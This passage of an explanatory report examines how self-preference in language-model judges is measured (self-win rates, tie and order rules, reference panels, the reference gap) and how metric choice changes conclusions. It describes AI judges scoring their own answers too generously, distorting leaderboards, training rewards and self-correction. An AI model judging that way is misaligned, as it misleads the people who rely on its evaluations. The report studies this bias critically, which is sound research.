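# How self-preference in language-model judges is measured, and how the choice of metric changes the conclusion

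## What is self-preference in a model judge, and why is it hard to measure?

A model judge is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to assess answers. It takes a question, one or more answers and instructions on what counts as a good answer, and it returns a choice, a score or a ranking. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Researchers have reported it since 2023, but they measure it in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same judge.

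People use model judges because much of what language models now produce has no answer key. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models each carried out 178 requests from users of a scientific research assistant. None of the 1,602 results could be checked against a correct answer, so three model judges scored them all. Human experts could do the scoring, but they cost more. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports paying $77.81 to have models score 2,000 answers and estimates that human annotation would cost $5,000 to $7,500.

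Public leaderboards depend on judges too. Artificial Analysis ranks models partly by a test of office work in which a judge picks the better of two submissions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the judges are Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose makers all have models on the leaderboard. The firm uses three judges to reduce bias toward a judge's own model or model family. But only one of the three decides each comparison, so the panel reduces the effect of self-preference without removing it.

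In training, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward that steers a model toward some outputs and away from others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a set-up in which one network both writes and grades the answers for tasks that simple rules cannot check. Anthropic has its model Claude rank possible responses, and the rankings can help train later versions of Claude. Judges are also used in self-correction, where a model answers, a critic assesses the answer, and the model revises it. *Critique-RL* (2025) formalizes this loop. The critic may be the same model, as in an early form of Anthropic's training method, which taught a model to critique and revise its own responses. A judge that grades its own outputs too generously would distort rankings, reinforce its own habits in training and leave its mistakes uncorrected in self-correction.

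### Formats, and the order of the answers

In pairwise evaluation, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In pointwise evaluation, it scores each answer separately. In listwise evaluation, it ranks a set of answers from best to worst. *JudgeStealer* (2026) uses these standard terms.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as models are added. Eight models make 28 pairs for every question. Scoring each answer separately requires fewer judgments, but scores can miss small differences. They also depend on the judge's severity, meaning how harshly or generously it scores all answers, whoever wrote them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) warns that a judge can appear to prefer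 its own answers simply because it is lenient.

Studies can also combine formats. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions, then had each model judge all eight answers to each question. The judges scored every answer on five criteria and ranked the eight answers at the same time. The ranking did not have to follow the scores, so a judge could give its own answer a middling score and still rank it first. Each ranking also yields seven pairwise comparisons between the judge's own answer and a competitor's.

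When a judge sees several answers together, their order can affect the verdict, which is called position bias. Most of the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 favoured the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), however, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position bias on the same material. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when 1,120 pairs were shown in reverse order, the verdicts failed to match 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model. Order can also matter when a judge scores answers separately. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that reordering the criteria in a scoring guide can move the scores enough to change a ranking.

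Position bias can be mistaken for self-preference. If an experimenter always puts the judge's own answer first, a judge that always picks the first answer will appear to favour itself every time. Position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and those are the pairs on which a slight self-preference could change the verdict.

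The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and merge the two verdicts, but the merging rule varies. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders, and otherwise called a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, also called a tie when the two choices conflicted, but if one order gave a choice and the other a tie, they kept the choice. *MatrixReward* (2026) averaged the two outcomes, with a tie worth half a point to each answer.

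The merging rule alone can move the result a long way. Take an invented judge and 100 pairs, each shown in both orders:

- on 50 pairs it picks its own answer both times;
- on 20 it picks the other answer both times;
- on 10 it picks its own answer once and declares a tie once;
- on 20 it picks its own answer in one order and the other answer in the reverse order.

The judge's own answers win 50 times under Zheng and colleagues' rule and 60 times under Chen and colleagues' rule. Averaging gives them 67.5 points out of 100. A published rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

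Swapping is impractical for long lists, since eight answers have 40,320 possible orders. Ansari and colleagues instead shuffled the answers at random for each judge and question, estimated how much each position shifted an answer's rank, and subtracted that shift.

### What counts as the better answer

Swapping makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't show whether they are right. To check that, researchers need a reference judgment, a verdict they treat as the true quality of an answer (some papers call it "gold" or "oracle"). It can come from an answer key, human raters or other models.

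An answer key is the most reliable of these standards. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers, multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks that can be checked by running the code. To test whether a judge picks the better answer, they kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. If both are correct, the judge's preference may come down to style, and if both are wrong, neither choice is right. This method has limited coverage because answer keys exist mainly for questions that don't need a judge.

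Human raters can assess open-ended work, but they disagree. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained people rate each answer and used the mean as the reference. All three agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), averaged only 0.28. Much of this gap is probably due to lopsided ratings, because raters will often agree by chance when nearly every answer gets a high mark. Still, the human reference is noisy, so a judge that disagrees with it is not always wrong.

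The cheapest reference is the verdict of other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses the majority vote of three models for some tasks and the verdict of a single strong model, GPT-5, for others, after testing GPT-5's instructions against a small set of human judgments. Such a reference may not be neutral, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points to evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. If the reference models share the judge's preferences, they will agree with its verdicts, and the judge will appear to have no self-preference.

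### Seventy picks out of a hundred

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Its self-win rate, the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer, is 70%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since a fair coin would land heads at least 70 times in only about four of every 100,000 runs of 100 flips. But at least three quite different kinds of judge would produce the same rate.

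The first judge is fair. It writes the better answer on 70 questions, and all its verdicts are correct. The second is biased. It writes the better answer on only 50 questions and picks its own answer on all of them, but it also picks its own answer on 20 of the 50 questions where the other model did better. The third cannot tell good answers from bad ones, so it picks the longer one. It also writes the better answer on 50 questions, but its answer is the longer one on 70, 35 where it is better and 35 where it is worse.

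To separate them, we have to sort the verdicts into four cells, by which answer is better according to the reference and which one the judge picks. Three of the cell names below follow Roytburg and colleagues, and each letter is the number of comparisons in that cell.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference prefers the judge's own answer** | recognised merit (*a*) | unrecognised merit (*b*) |
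| **Reference prefers the other answer** | unearned credit (*c*) | fair concession (*d*) |

Ties have no cell, so a study must drop them or divide them between cells. The top row gives the base rate, the share of comparisons in which the reference prefers the judge's own answer: (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). The left column gives the self-win rate: (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). With an accurate reference, the three invented judges look like this:

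| Judge | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Base rate | Self-win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair, with better answers | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
| Biased, with equal answers | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| Cannot tell, with equal answers | 35 | 15 | 35 | 15 | 50% | 70% |

We can now distinguish the fair judge from the other two. Those two are harder to tell apart, and whether both count as biased depends on how we define bias.

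### What "bias" can mean

"Bias" may mean the self-win rate minus the base rate. Both rates include *a*, which cancels, so the difference is unearned credit minus unrecognised merit, (*c* − *b*), divided by the number of comparisons. It is zero for the fair judge and 20 percentage points for each of the other two.

This quantity has an awkward property: a judge can score high or low on it with no favouritism at all. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the arithmetic for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect, and it carries over to pairs. Let θ be the base rate, *q*₁ the chance that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better, and *q*₀ the chance that it picks the other answer when the other is better. The expected self-win rate is then

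(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1) θ + (1 − *q*₀).

Suppose a judge errs 20% of the time whether or not its own answer is better, so that *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 0.8. If its answers are better in 80% of comparisons, it will pick them in 68%, which looks like a 12-point bias against itself. If they are better in only 20%, it will pick them in 32%, which looks like a 12-point bias toward itself. The apparent bias reverses because the relative quality of the judge's answers changes, even though its error rate stays the same.

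Counting errors within each row of the table avoids this. "Bias" then means excess errors in the judge's own favour, which is the rate at which it picks itself when the other answer is better, *c* / (*c* + *d*), minus the rate at which it picks the other answer when its own is better, *b* / (*a* + *b*). The two rates are equal for the careless judge, so the excess is zero, as it should be. They are 40% and 0% for the biased judge, and 70% and 30% for the judge that goes by length, so the excess is 40 points for both.

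Some studies report only the first of these rates. Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own worse answer "harmful" self-preference, as opposed to the "legitimate" kind, and measure how often it occurs as *c* / (*c* + *d*). By this measure, the judge that chooses by length looks much worse than the biased judge (70% against 40%), although it ignores who wrote each answer.

In the remaining sense, self-preference is an effect of authorship itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues define self-bias as systematically scoring one's own answers above equally good answers from other models. Roytburg and colleagues define it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. Measuring either requires a matched control, in which another model's answer of similar quality replaces the judge's own. The four cells lack this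 control because every comparison in them involves an answer by the judge.

Suppose the stand-ins for the two invented judges also match the original answers in length. The judge that decides by length will pick the stand-ins 70 times, as often as it picked the originals, so authorship accounts for none of its 20-point excess. If the biased judge was responding to authorship, its count will drop to 50.

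A judge that picks at random will score zero on this test, so a zero doesn't show that a judge is good. Yang and colleagues therefore first check that a judge can find the better answer in at least 80% of pairs with a large gap in quality. A positive result doesn't show why the judge favours its own answers. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names in their main test, but a model's habits of wording remain in its answers. The judge may recognise its own text or just rate familiar phrasing highly, and either would raise the ratings of its own answers.

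## What does the rate at which a judge picks its own answers show?

The self-win rate is the easiest measure of self-preference to compute, because it requires only the judge's verdicts. To call a given rate bias, a researcher has to compare it with a baseline, which is usually 50% and often unstated. That baseline is right only if the two sets of answers are equally good and every comparison produces a winner.

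Chen and colleagues define the measure formally as the self-preference ratio (SPR). For a judge that meets *G* opponents on *D* questions,

SPR = (1 / *GD*) Σ *w*(*x*, *g*).

The sum runs over every question *x* and every opponent *g*. The term *w* is 1 if the judge picks its own answer after the verdicts from the two orders are merged, and 0 otherwise. In the mathematics test, eleven judges each faced the same seven opponents on 500 problems. Each judge's ratio therefore covers 3,500 comparisons and equals the unweighted average of its self-win rates against the seven opponents.

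### Weaker opponents and frequent ties

Those seven rates can differ widely for the same judge. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, picked its own mathematics answer in 86.4% of comparisons with Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, and in 15.8% of comparisons with GPT-4o. Its average was 55.2%, but it would have been 77.4% against only the three opponents it beat most often and 32.5% against only the three it beat least often (own calculations from the published rates). On multiple-choice questions the range was wider still, from 92.9% against Llama-3.2-1B to 4.3% against GPT-4o.

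Chen and colleagues kept the opponents fixed, which stops one judge from looking more biased than another because it faced weaker opponents. But this doesn't make 50% the neutral rate for any judge. The judges' own answers also still differed in quality, and the judges that solved more problems picked their own answers more often.

The rate also depends on how ties are counted. The self-preference ratio treats a tie as a loss, because the tie stays in the denominator but adds nothing to the numerator. Suppose a judge picks its own answer 40 times in 100, picks the other answer 20 times and calls 40 ties. Its self-win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 60% if they count as half a win, and 66.7% if the researcher drops them. When ties count as losses, a judge with no self-preference, comparing equally good answers, would score (1 − *t*)/2, where *t* is the share of ties. Here that is 30%,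 so a rate of 40% is above neutral.

Without *t*, a low ratio is hard to interpret, because the judge may have marked its own answers down or may have produced many ties. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, picked its own mathematics answer only 1.7% of the time. More likely than not marking itself down, nearly all its comparisons ended in ties, either because it declared them or because its verdict flipped when the order of the answers changed. Its rate stayed between 1.2% and 2.4% against all seven opponents, which ranged from a model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. A judge that was weighing the answers would presumably have picked itself more often against the weakest of them.

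### The own-other score gap

When a judge scores answers one at a time, the counterpart of the self-win rate is the own-other score gap, which is the judge's mean score for its own answers minus its mean score for other models' answers. The unstated baseline is zero. An advantage of the gap over raw scores is that it stays the same if the judge raises every score by the same amount, such as half a point.

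The gap between a judge's mean score for its own answers and its mean score for other answers reflects differences in quality as well as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated judge whose score is 0.8 times an answer's true quality, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the judge wrote the answer. The gap is therefore 0.8 times the difference in mean quality, plus 0.25. If the judge's answers are as good as the others on average, the gap equals the bonus. If they are 0.3 worse, the gap is 0.01 and the bias is barely visible. If they are 0.3 better, the gap is 0.49, nearly double the bonus (own calculations from the published formula).

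Real scores are even harder to interpret, because judges tend to give all models high scores. When Spiliopoulou and colleagues tabulated the mean scores that nine models gave one another, most fell between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude v2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to score their own answers higher, but the table didn't specify how large a difference would count as bias.

### What the first studies compared

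Four studies from 2023 and 2024 established self-preference as a research topic. All four tested models that have long been superseded, and only one directly compared the judges' treatment of their own answers with human verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues had six models answer 80 two-part questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 judged than when people did, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 judged. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some models other than themselves, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether self-preference was real. Their figures also leave out ties, including every case in which the judge changed its verdict when the answers were shown in the opposite order. This may exclude many of Claude-v1's judgments, since in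 a separate test with very similar answers it gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time.

The other three studies relied on comparisons between a judge's own answers and other models' answers. Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 evaluators on summaries of 500 articles from each of two news collections. These were not judges in the present sense, since nobody asked them for an opinion. Each scored a summary by how probable its wording was according to the underlying language model:

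score = Σ *w*ₜ log *p*(word *t* | earlier words, source text),

where the weights *w*ₜ are normally equal. The evaluators tended to give their highest scores to summaries from their own underlying model. That is close to what one would expect by construction, because a model tends to write what it finds probable. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues rescaled each evaluator's scores so that its lowest-scoring model got 0 and its highest-scoring model got 1, which can make a slight lead look like a large one. They did use human ratings, for 100 summaries from each of two further collections, but only to see whether the evaluators' scores rose and fell with them. None did so strongly, and Liu and colleagues considered the samples too small for a firm conclusion.

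In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had models compare answers to 50 questions and counted a pick only if the judge made it with the answers in both orders. GPT-4 picked its own answers 78% of the time, ChatGPT 58% and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, 28%. They also collected human rankings but did not use them to test whether these picks were deserved, and they acknowledged that a stronger model may write better answers. They thought quality was unlikely to explain the picks, because when they measured how closely each model's answers resembled a sample answer, the scores ranged only from about 0.81 to 0.86. This is weak evidence, since a measure on which GPT-4 scores within 0.05 of much smaller models may be too coarse to detect the differences that matter.

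Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used 1,000 articles from each of the same two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with the other two models' summaries and with human-written ones. On XSUM, GPT-4's average confidence in its own summary was 70.5%. Panickssery and colleagues also had GPT-4 score these summaries separately from 1 to 5, then divided its score for its own summary by the sum of the two scores. The result ranged from 51% to 60%, depending on the opponent. The two scales are not comparable, because even a full point's advantage, 5 against 4, comes to only 55.6% on the second.

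Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality, so they argued indirectly. If two models judge the same pairs of summaries by the same standard, their self-win rates against each other must add up to 100%. The measured rates added up to more than that, so on some articles each judge preferred its own summary. Both judges can be right only if the two summaries are good in ways that reasonable readers would rank differently.

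The argument is sound, but it cannot show which judge is at fault. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the self-preference ratio) reports an example. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, and Llama gave itself 50.0% against Qwen, for a total of 102.3%. Only Qwen's rate is above 50%, but a panel of three other models gave Qwen 54.5%. If the panel is right, Qwen slightly underrated itself and the excess over 100% came from Llama.

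Later work has weakened the early findings but not overturned them. Roytburg and colleagues found that only 51% of the examples in previous findings stayed statistically significant after controlling for judges being poor at hard questions, though those examples accounted for most of the measured preference.

### One order or both

The figures from 2023 and 2024 are also hard to compare because the studies handled the order in which answers were shown differently. Panickssery and colleagues averaged each judge's confidence over the two orders, but they also published how often each judge picked the same summary both times, so three rules can be applied to the same judgments. The last two columns are this report's own calculations from those shares.

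| Judge and articles | Average over both orders | Own summary picked in both orders | Own picks after dropping reversals | Neutral rate if both orders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, XSUM | 70.5% | 59.3% | 76.7% | 38.6% |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 58.2% | 30.2% | 71.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama 2, XSUM | 51.1% | 13.0% | 53.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 91.2% | 87.7% | 96.3% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 43.1% | 15.1% | 31.3% | 24.2% |

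On XSUM, GPT-3.5 appears to favour its own summaries heavily (71.6%), slightly (58.2%) or not at all (30.2%), depending on how the rate is calculated. Even the 30.2% rate indicates self-preference, because GPT-3.5 reversed its verdict on 57.8% of the pairs and, with no preference, would have consistently picked its own summary only 21.1% of the time. Dropping the reversals makes 50% the neutral point again, but it exaggerates any preference for or against the judge's own summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, where GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the other summaries, dropping the reversals lowered its rate from 43.1% to 31.3%.

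Because 50% is the wrong baseline for their rule, Koo and colleagues used 24%, the rate they got by picking at random. But that baseline suits only a judge that reverses its verdict as often as random picking would. InstructGPT's verdict followed position in 38% of all its comparisons. If the share was the same for pairs that included its own answer, its neutral rate was 31% (own calculation). Its 28% rate of picking its own answers was then slightly below neutral, not slightly above as the 24% baseline implies.

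The same rule complicates another result from Koo and colleagues. When they replaced anonymous labels with the models' real names, GPT-4's self-win rate fell from 78% to 6%. The share of all comparisons in which GPT-4 followed position also rose, from 23% to 79%, and they suggest that this may have caused the drop. Following position more often left GPT-4 fewer chances to pick its own answer in both orders, so the lower self-win rate may not mean that its self-preference weakened.

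Letting judges call a tie had a similar effect on some of them. InstructGPT called a tie 88% of the time, and its self-win rate dropped from 28% to 4%. Vicuna, a small open model, called a tie 99% of the time, and its rate dropped from 27% to zero. GPT-4 hardly used the option, and its rate went from 78% to 77%. Without the option of a tie, InstructGPT and Vicuna may have picked a winner mainly because they were told to.

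### The lift on a leaderboard

Despite these faults, the raw self-win rate has a practical use. It is the score the judge's own model would get on a leaderboard that ranks models by how often that judge prefers their answers, provided the leaderboard uses the same opponents and the same rules for ties and answer order.

In *Towards Reliable Generative AI-Driven Scaffolding* (2025), a study of AI-written guidance for students, the choice of judge would decide whether GPT-4 Turbo was roughly level with its rivals or far ahead of them. GPT-4 Turbo preferred its own guidance to GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 76.7% of comparisons and to Gemini Pro's in 76.2%. Its verdicts were on average 24.7 percentage points more favourable to itself than those of the other two models, which implies that they preferred its guidance in about 52% of comparisons. On the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of *d* points corresponds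 to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), 52% is a lead of about 14 points and 76.5% a lead of about 205 (own calculation).

An organiser may want to prevent a swing of that size without having to decide who is right. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests using one model or model family only as a judge, never as a competitor. It argues that a panel would be more robust if it decided by majority vote and excluded any judge related to the model being assessed. Either rule would remove GPT-4 Turbo's vote on its own guidance, and its lead along with it. But GPT-4 Turbo may well have written the better guidance, and the two judges that rated it about level were its competitors.

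## What changes when other judges assess the same answers?

The two other judges disagreed with GPT-4 Turbo about its guidance. Their verdicts replaced the assumed baseline of 50% with an estimate of how good the answers were. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a metric by taking the judge's self-win rate and subtracting the win rate that a panel of other models gives the same answers. They call the result the DBG score, for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge", though "reference gap" is a plainer name.

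### Deriving the reference gap

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning. If a judge scores two answers *S*(A) and *S*(B), it picks A with probability σ(*S*(A) − *S*(B)), where

σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

This function, the sigmoid, equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 or 0 as they move apart.

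Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge's score for an answer is its true quality, plus a bonus *b* if the judge wrote it. Let *d* be the lead in true quality of the judge's own answer over the other one. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(*d* + *b*), and an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(*d*). The reference gap is the average difference over all questions:

gap = average of [σ(*d* + *b*) − σ(*d*)].

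Without a bonus, the gap is zero, however good or bad the judge's answers are. With a small bonus, the gap is roughly the average of σ′(*d*) × *b*, where σ′(*d*) = σ(*d*)(1 − σ(*d*)) is the slope of the sigmoid. If the bonus is unrelated to the quality lead, the gap is proportional to the average bonus, by a factor that depends on how evenly matched the two models are.

Nobody can observe σ(*d*), so the majority verdict of a panel stands in for it. The panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. The judges under test were open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, most of them also from 2024, so the results for particular models are now dated. They answered 500 items from each of three collections: AlpacaEval (general requests), WMT19 (German sentences to translate into English) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Each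 judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability won.

Counting wins departs from the formula, which averages probabilities. Chen, Wang and colleagues reply that the difference is small when the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. On close pairs it can be large. If a judge gave its own answer a 52% chance on every question, its answers would win every time. In effect, the experiment measures how often the bonus changes the verdict, which happens when the judge's own answer is worse by less than *b*.

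### One judge, three baselines

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, picked its own AlpacaEval answer over that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 93.0% of the time. The table also shows the rates for three other judges that chose between their own answers and Llama's. The last three columns are differences calculated for this report from the published rates.

| Judge | Own verdict | Opponent's verdict | Panel's verdict | Own minus 50% | Own minus opponent's | Own minus panel's |
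|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 87.6% | 92.4% | +43.0 | +5.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 53.4% | 60.2% | +12.8 | +9.4 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 44.2% | 49.0% | +3.8 | +9.6 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 50.0% | 54.5% | +2.3 | +2.3 | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B looks by far the most biased of the four models when compared with an even split, but almost fair when compared with the panel. The DeepSeek model barely exceeds 50%, yet it has the largest gap from the panel. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's measured bias changes from positive to negative, because its rate is above 50% but the panel rated its answers even higher.

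The opponent's verdict is a poor baseline because the opponent may favour itself too. The difference between two rivals' verdicts is the sum of their reference gaps. For QwQ-32B, the 5.4-point difference is its own gap of 0.6 plus Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's gap of 4.8, so if the panel is right, most of the disagreement came from Llama.

These differences rest on few verdicts. On 500 questions, a gap of 0.6 points is a net difference of three verdicts. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of the questions, chance gives the gap a standard error of about 2.2 points (own calculation). On that assumption, only the DeepSeek model's gap exceeds two standard errors, or about 4.4 points, and so stands out clearly from zero.

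### The same bias in an uneven pairing

Suppose a judge adds a bonus of *b* = 0.5 to its own answers. Against an equally good opponent (*d* = 0), it picks its own answer 62.2% of the time instead of 50%, a gap of 12.2 points. If its answers are better by *d* = 2, an unbiased judge would pick them 88.1% of the time, and the bonus raises this to 92.4%, a gap of 4.3 points. If its answers are worse by the same amount, the gap is 6.3 points (own calculations). The bonus is the same in all three cases, but it changes fewer verdicts when one side's answers are much better.

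Gaps from different pairings are therefore not comparable. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's gap of 2.6 points is more than four times QwQ-32B's 0.6. But if we solve the formula for *b*, assuming for simplicity that *d* is the same on every question, the bonuses are 0.11 and 0.09 (own calculation). QwQ-32B's gap is small largely because its answers nearly always won.

This affects one of the main conclusions in *Beyond the Surface*, the conclusion that post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, does not make self-preference worse. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared models with their post-trained versions. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 25.6 points, and its post-trained version had a gap of 0.2. But the panel preferred the post-trained version's answers 81.8% of the time, so the two models were very unevenly matched.

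Their data also include fairer comparisons between models of similar size from different families, with three pairings before post-training and three after. Each pairing has two judges. After post-training, the average gap rises from 4.4 to 7.2 points on AlpacaEval, from 4.4 to 10.8 on TruthfulQA and from 1.9 to 3.4 on WMT19 (own calculations from the published rates). Six judges per group are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results suggest the opposite. Comparisons between large and small models carry the same risk, because the large model usually writes the better answers.

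### A judge that flips coins

The derivation assumes that a judge without a bonus is as good as the reference at telling answers apart. A judge that flips a coin, an extreme case of the careless judge described earlier, has no bonus but picks itself half the time. Its gap is therefore 50% minus its base rate, which is +40 points if the panel prefers its answers 10% of the time and −40 points if the panel prefers them 90% of the time.

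Llama-3.1-8B came close to this on TruthfulQA. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Opponent | Panel's win rate for Llama-3.1-8B | Its self-win rate | Reference gap | A coin's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 44.7% | 51.8% | +7.1 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2% | 51.1% | +9.9 | +8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.8% | 49.9% | +24.1 | +24.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.3% | 47.4% | +22.1 | +24.7 |

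The gap more than triples from the first row to the third, while the judge's behaviour hardly changes. These totals don't prove that the judge was guessing, because one could also reach 50% by favouring itself on some questions and recognising better answers on others. On the translations, its self-win rate varied from 34.8% to 45.3% depending on the opponent.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model with a gap of 41.7 points on AlpacaEval. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the questions on which the panel preferred the other answer. The model gave its own answers an average probability of 49.8% and gave losing answers by other models almost exactly the same probability, so the gap contained no measurable favouritism.

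A remedy can also look effective when the judge is only guessing. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, and Llama-3.1-8B's gap against Llama-3.1-70B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They conclude that a shared style reduces self-preference. But Llama-3.1-8B picked its own answers about as often after the rewriting (49.8%) as before (49.5%). The gap shrank because the panel's win rate for those answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. If the judge had chosen by coin flip, the gap would have fallen similarly, from 19.2 to 7.4 points (own calculation), so the rewriting may have made the answers more equal without making the judge any fairer.

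Something similar happened when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations. Llama's gap dropped from 10.5 to 2.1 points, but its self-win rate rose slightly, from 44.4% to 45.8%. The gap shrank because the panel rated Llama's answers almost ten points higher than before.

Guessing doesn't explain every negative gap. When Qwen2.5-72B's TruthfulQA answers were compared with those of its post-trained version, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 18.8% of the time, while the panel picked them 44.3% of the time. Guessing would have put the judge near 50%, above the panel's rate, so this judge did mark its own answers down compared with the panel.

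Verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped raise the same problem. In a smaller test of three commercial models, each judge reversed between 46% and 56% of its verdicts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Chen, Wang and colleagues dropped the reversed verdicts and compared the remaining self-win rate, 96.6%, with the panel's 88.0%. They suggest that Haiku may favour itself, but say that firmer results would require its output probabilities. However, the panel's 88.0% covers all the questions, including those on which Haiku reversed itself. If each reversal counts as half a win, Haiku's rate is 75.0% and its gap changes from +8.6 to −13.0 points. The gaps for the other two judges, Qwen-Plus and GLM-4-Plus, also change from positive to negative (own calculations). Neither method is sound, and a fair comparison would use the panel's win rate on only the questions where the judge was consistent.

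### When the panel is wrong

Random mistakes by the panel distort the gap in the opposite direction from the judge's own mistakes. If the panel errs on one question in five, a perfect judge whose answers are better 80% of the time will show a gap of +12 points (own calculation).

To check their panel, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests. For three pairs of models, the human win rates were within three percentage points of the panel's. People and the panel agreed on 74% of individual comparisons. An earlier version of the paper gives that figure for a single pair, in which the panel preferred the stronger model 66% of the time and people 63%. At those rates, they would agree on 54% of comparisons by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does, is about 0.43 (own calculation). The panel seems good enough to estimate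 an overall win rate, since its mistakes for and against the stronger model nearly cancelled out.

The panel is less reliable on the comparisons that produce the gap, where it disagrees with the judge. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) checked 283 verdicts by a similar panel (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on news summaries by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5. People agreed with the panel on 90.5% of the comparisons where the panel and Llama both preferred the GPT-3.5 summary, and on 84.7% of those where both preferred Llama's. Where Llama preferred its own summary and the panel did not, people agreed with the panel only 43.8% of the time. By human standards, then, more than half of this apparent self-preference was not an error. The check left out cases where Llama preferred the GPT-3.5 summary and the panel preferred Llama's, so we can't use it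 to correct the gap.

### Why three judges are not three opinions

Averaging the verdicts of a panel of judges removes only the biases that differ between its members. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect the members' individual biases to cancel out, and they report that any two members agreed on 81% to 87% of verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues found kappas of 0.60 to 0.68 between members and also took this as support for the panel. But judges that share a bias will also agree with one another, so agreement doesn't show that the biases cancel out.

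The formula gives a smaller gap when the panel shares the judge's taste. Suppose again that a judge adds a bonus of 0.5 to its own answers and faces an equal opponent. If every panel member also adds 0.3 to the judge's answers, perhaps because they like the same style, the gap falls from 12.2 to 4.8 points. If they add 0.3 to the opponent's answers instead, the gap rises to 19.7 points (own calculations).

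Two recent studies estimate how far judges' errors overlap. Both use the formula

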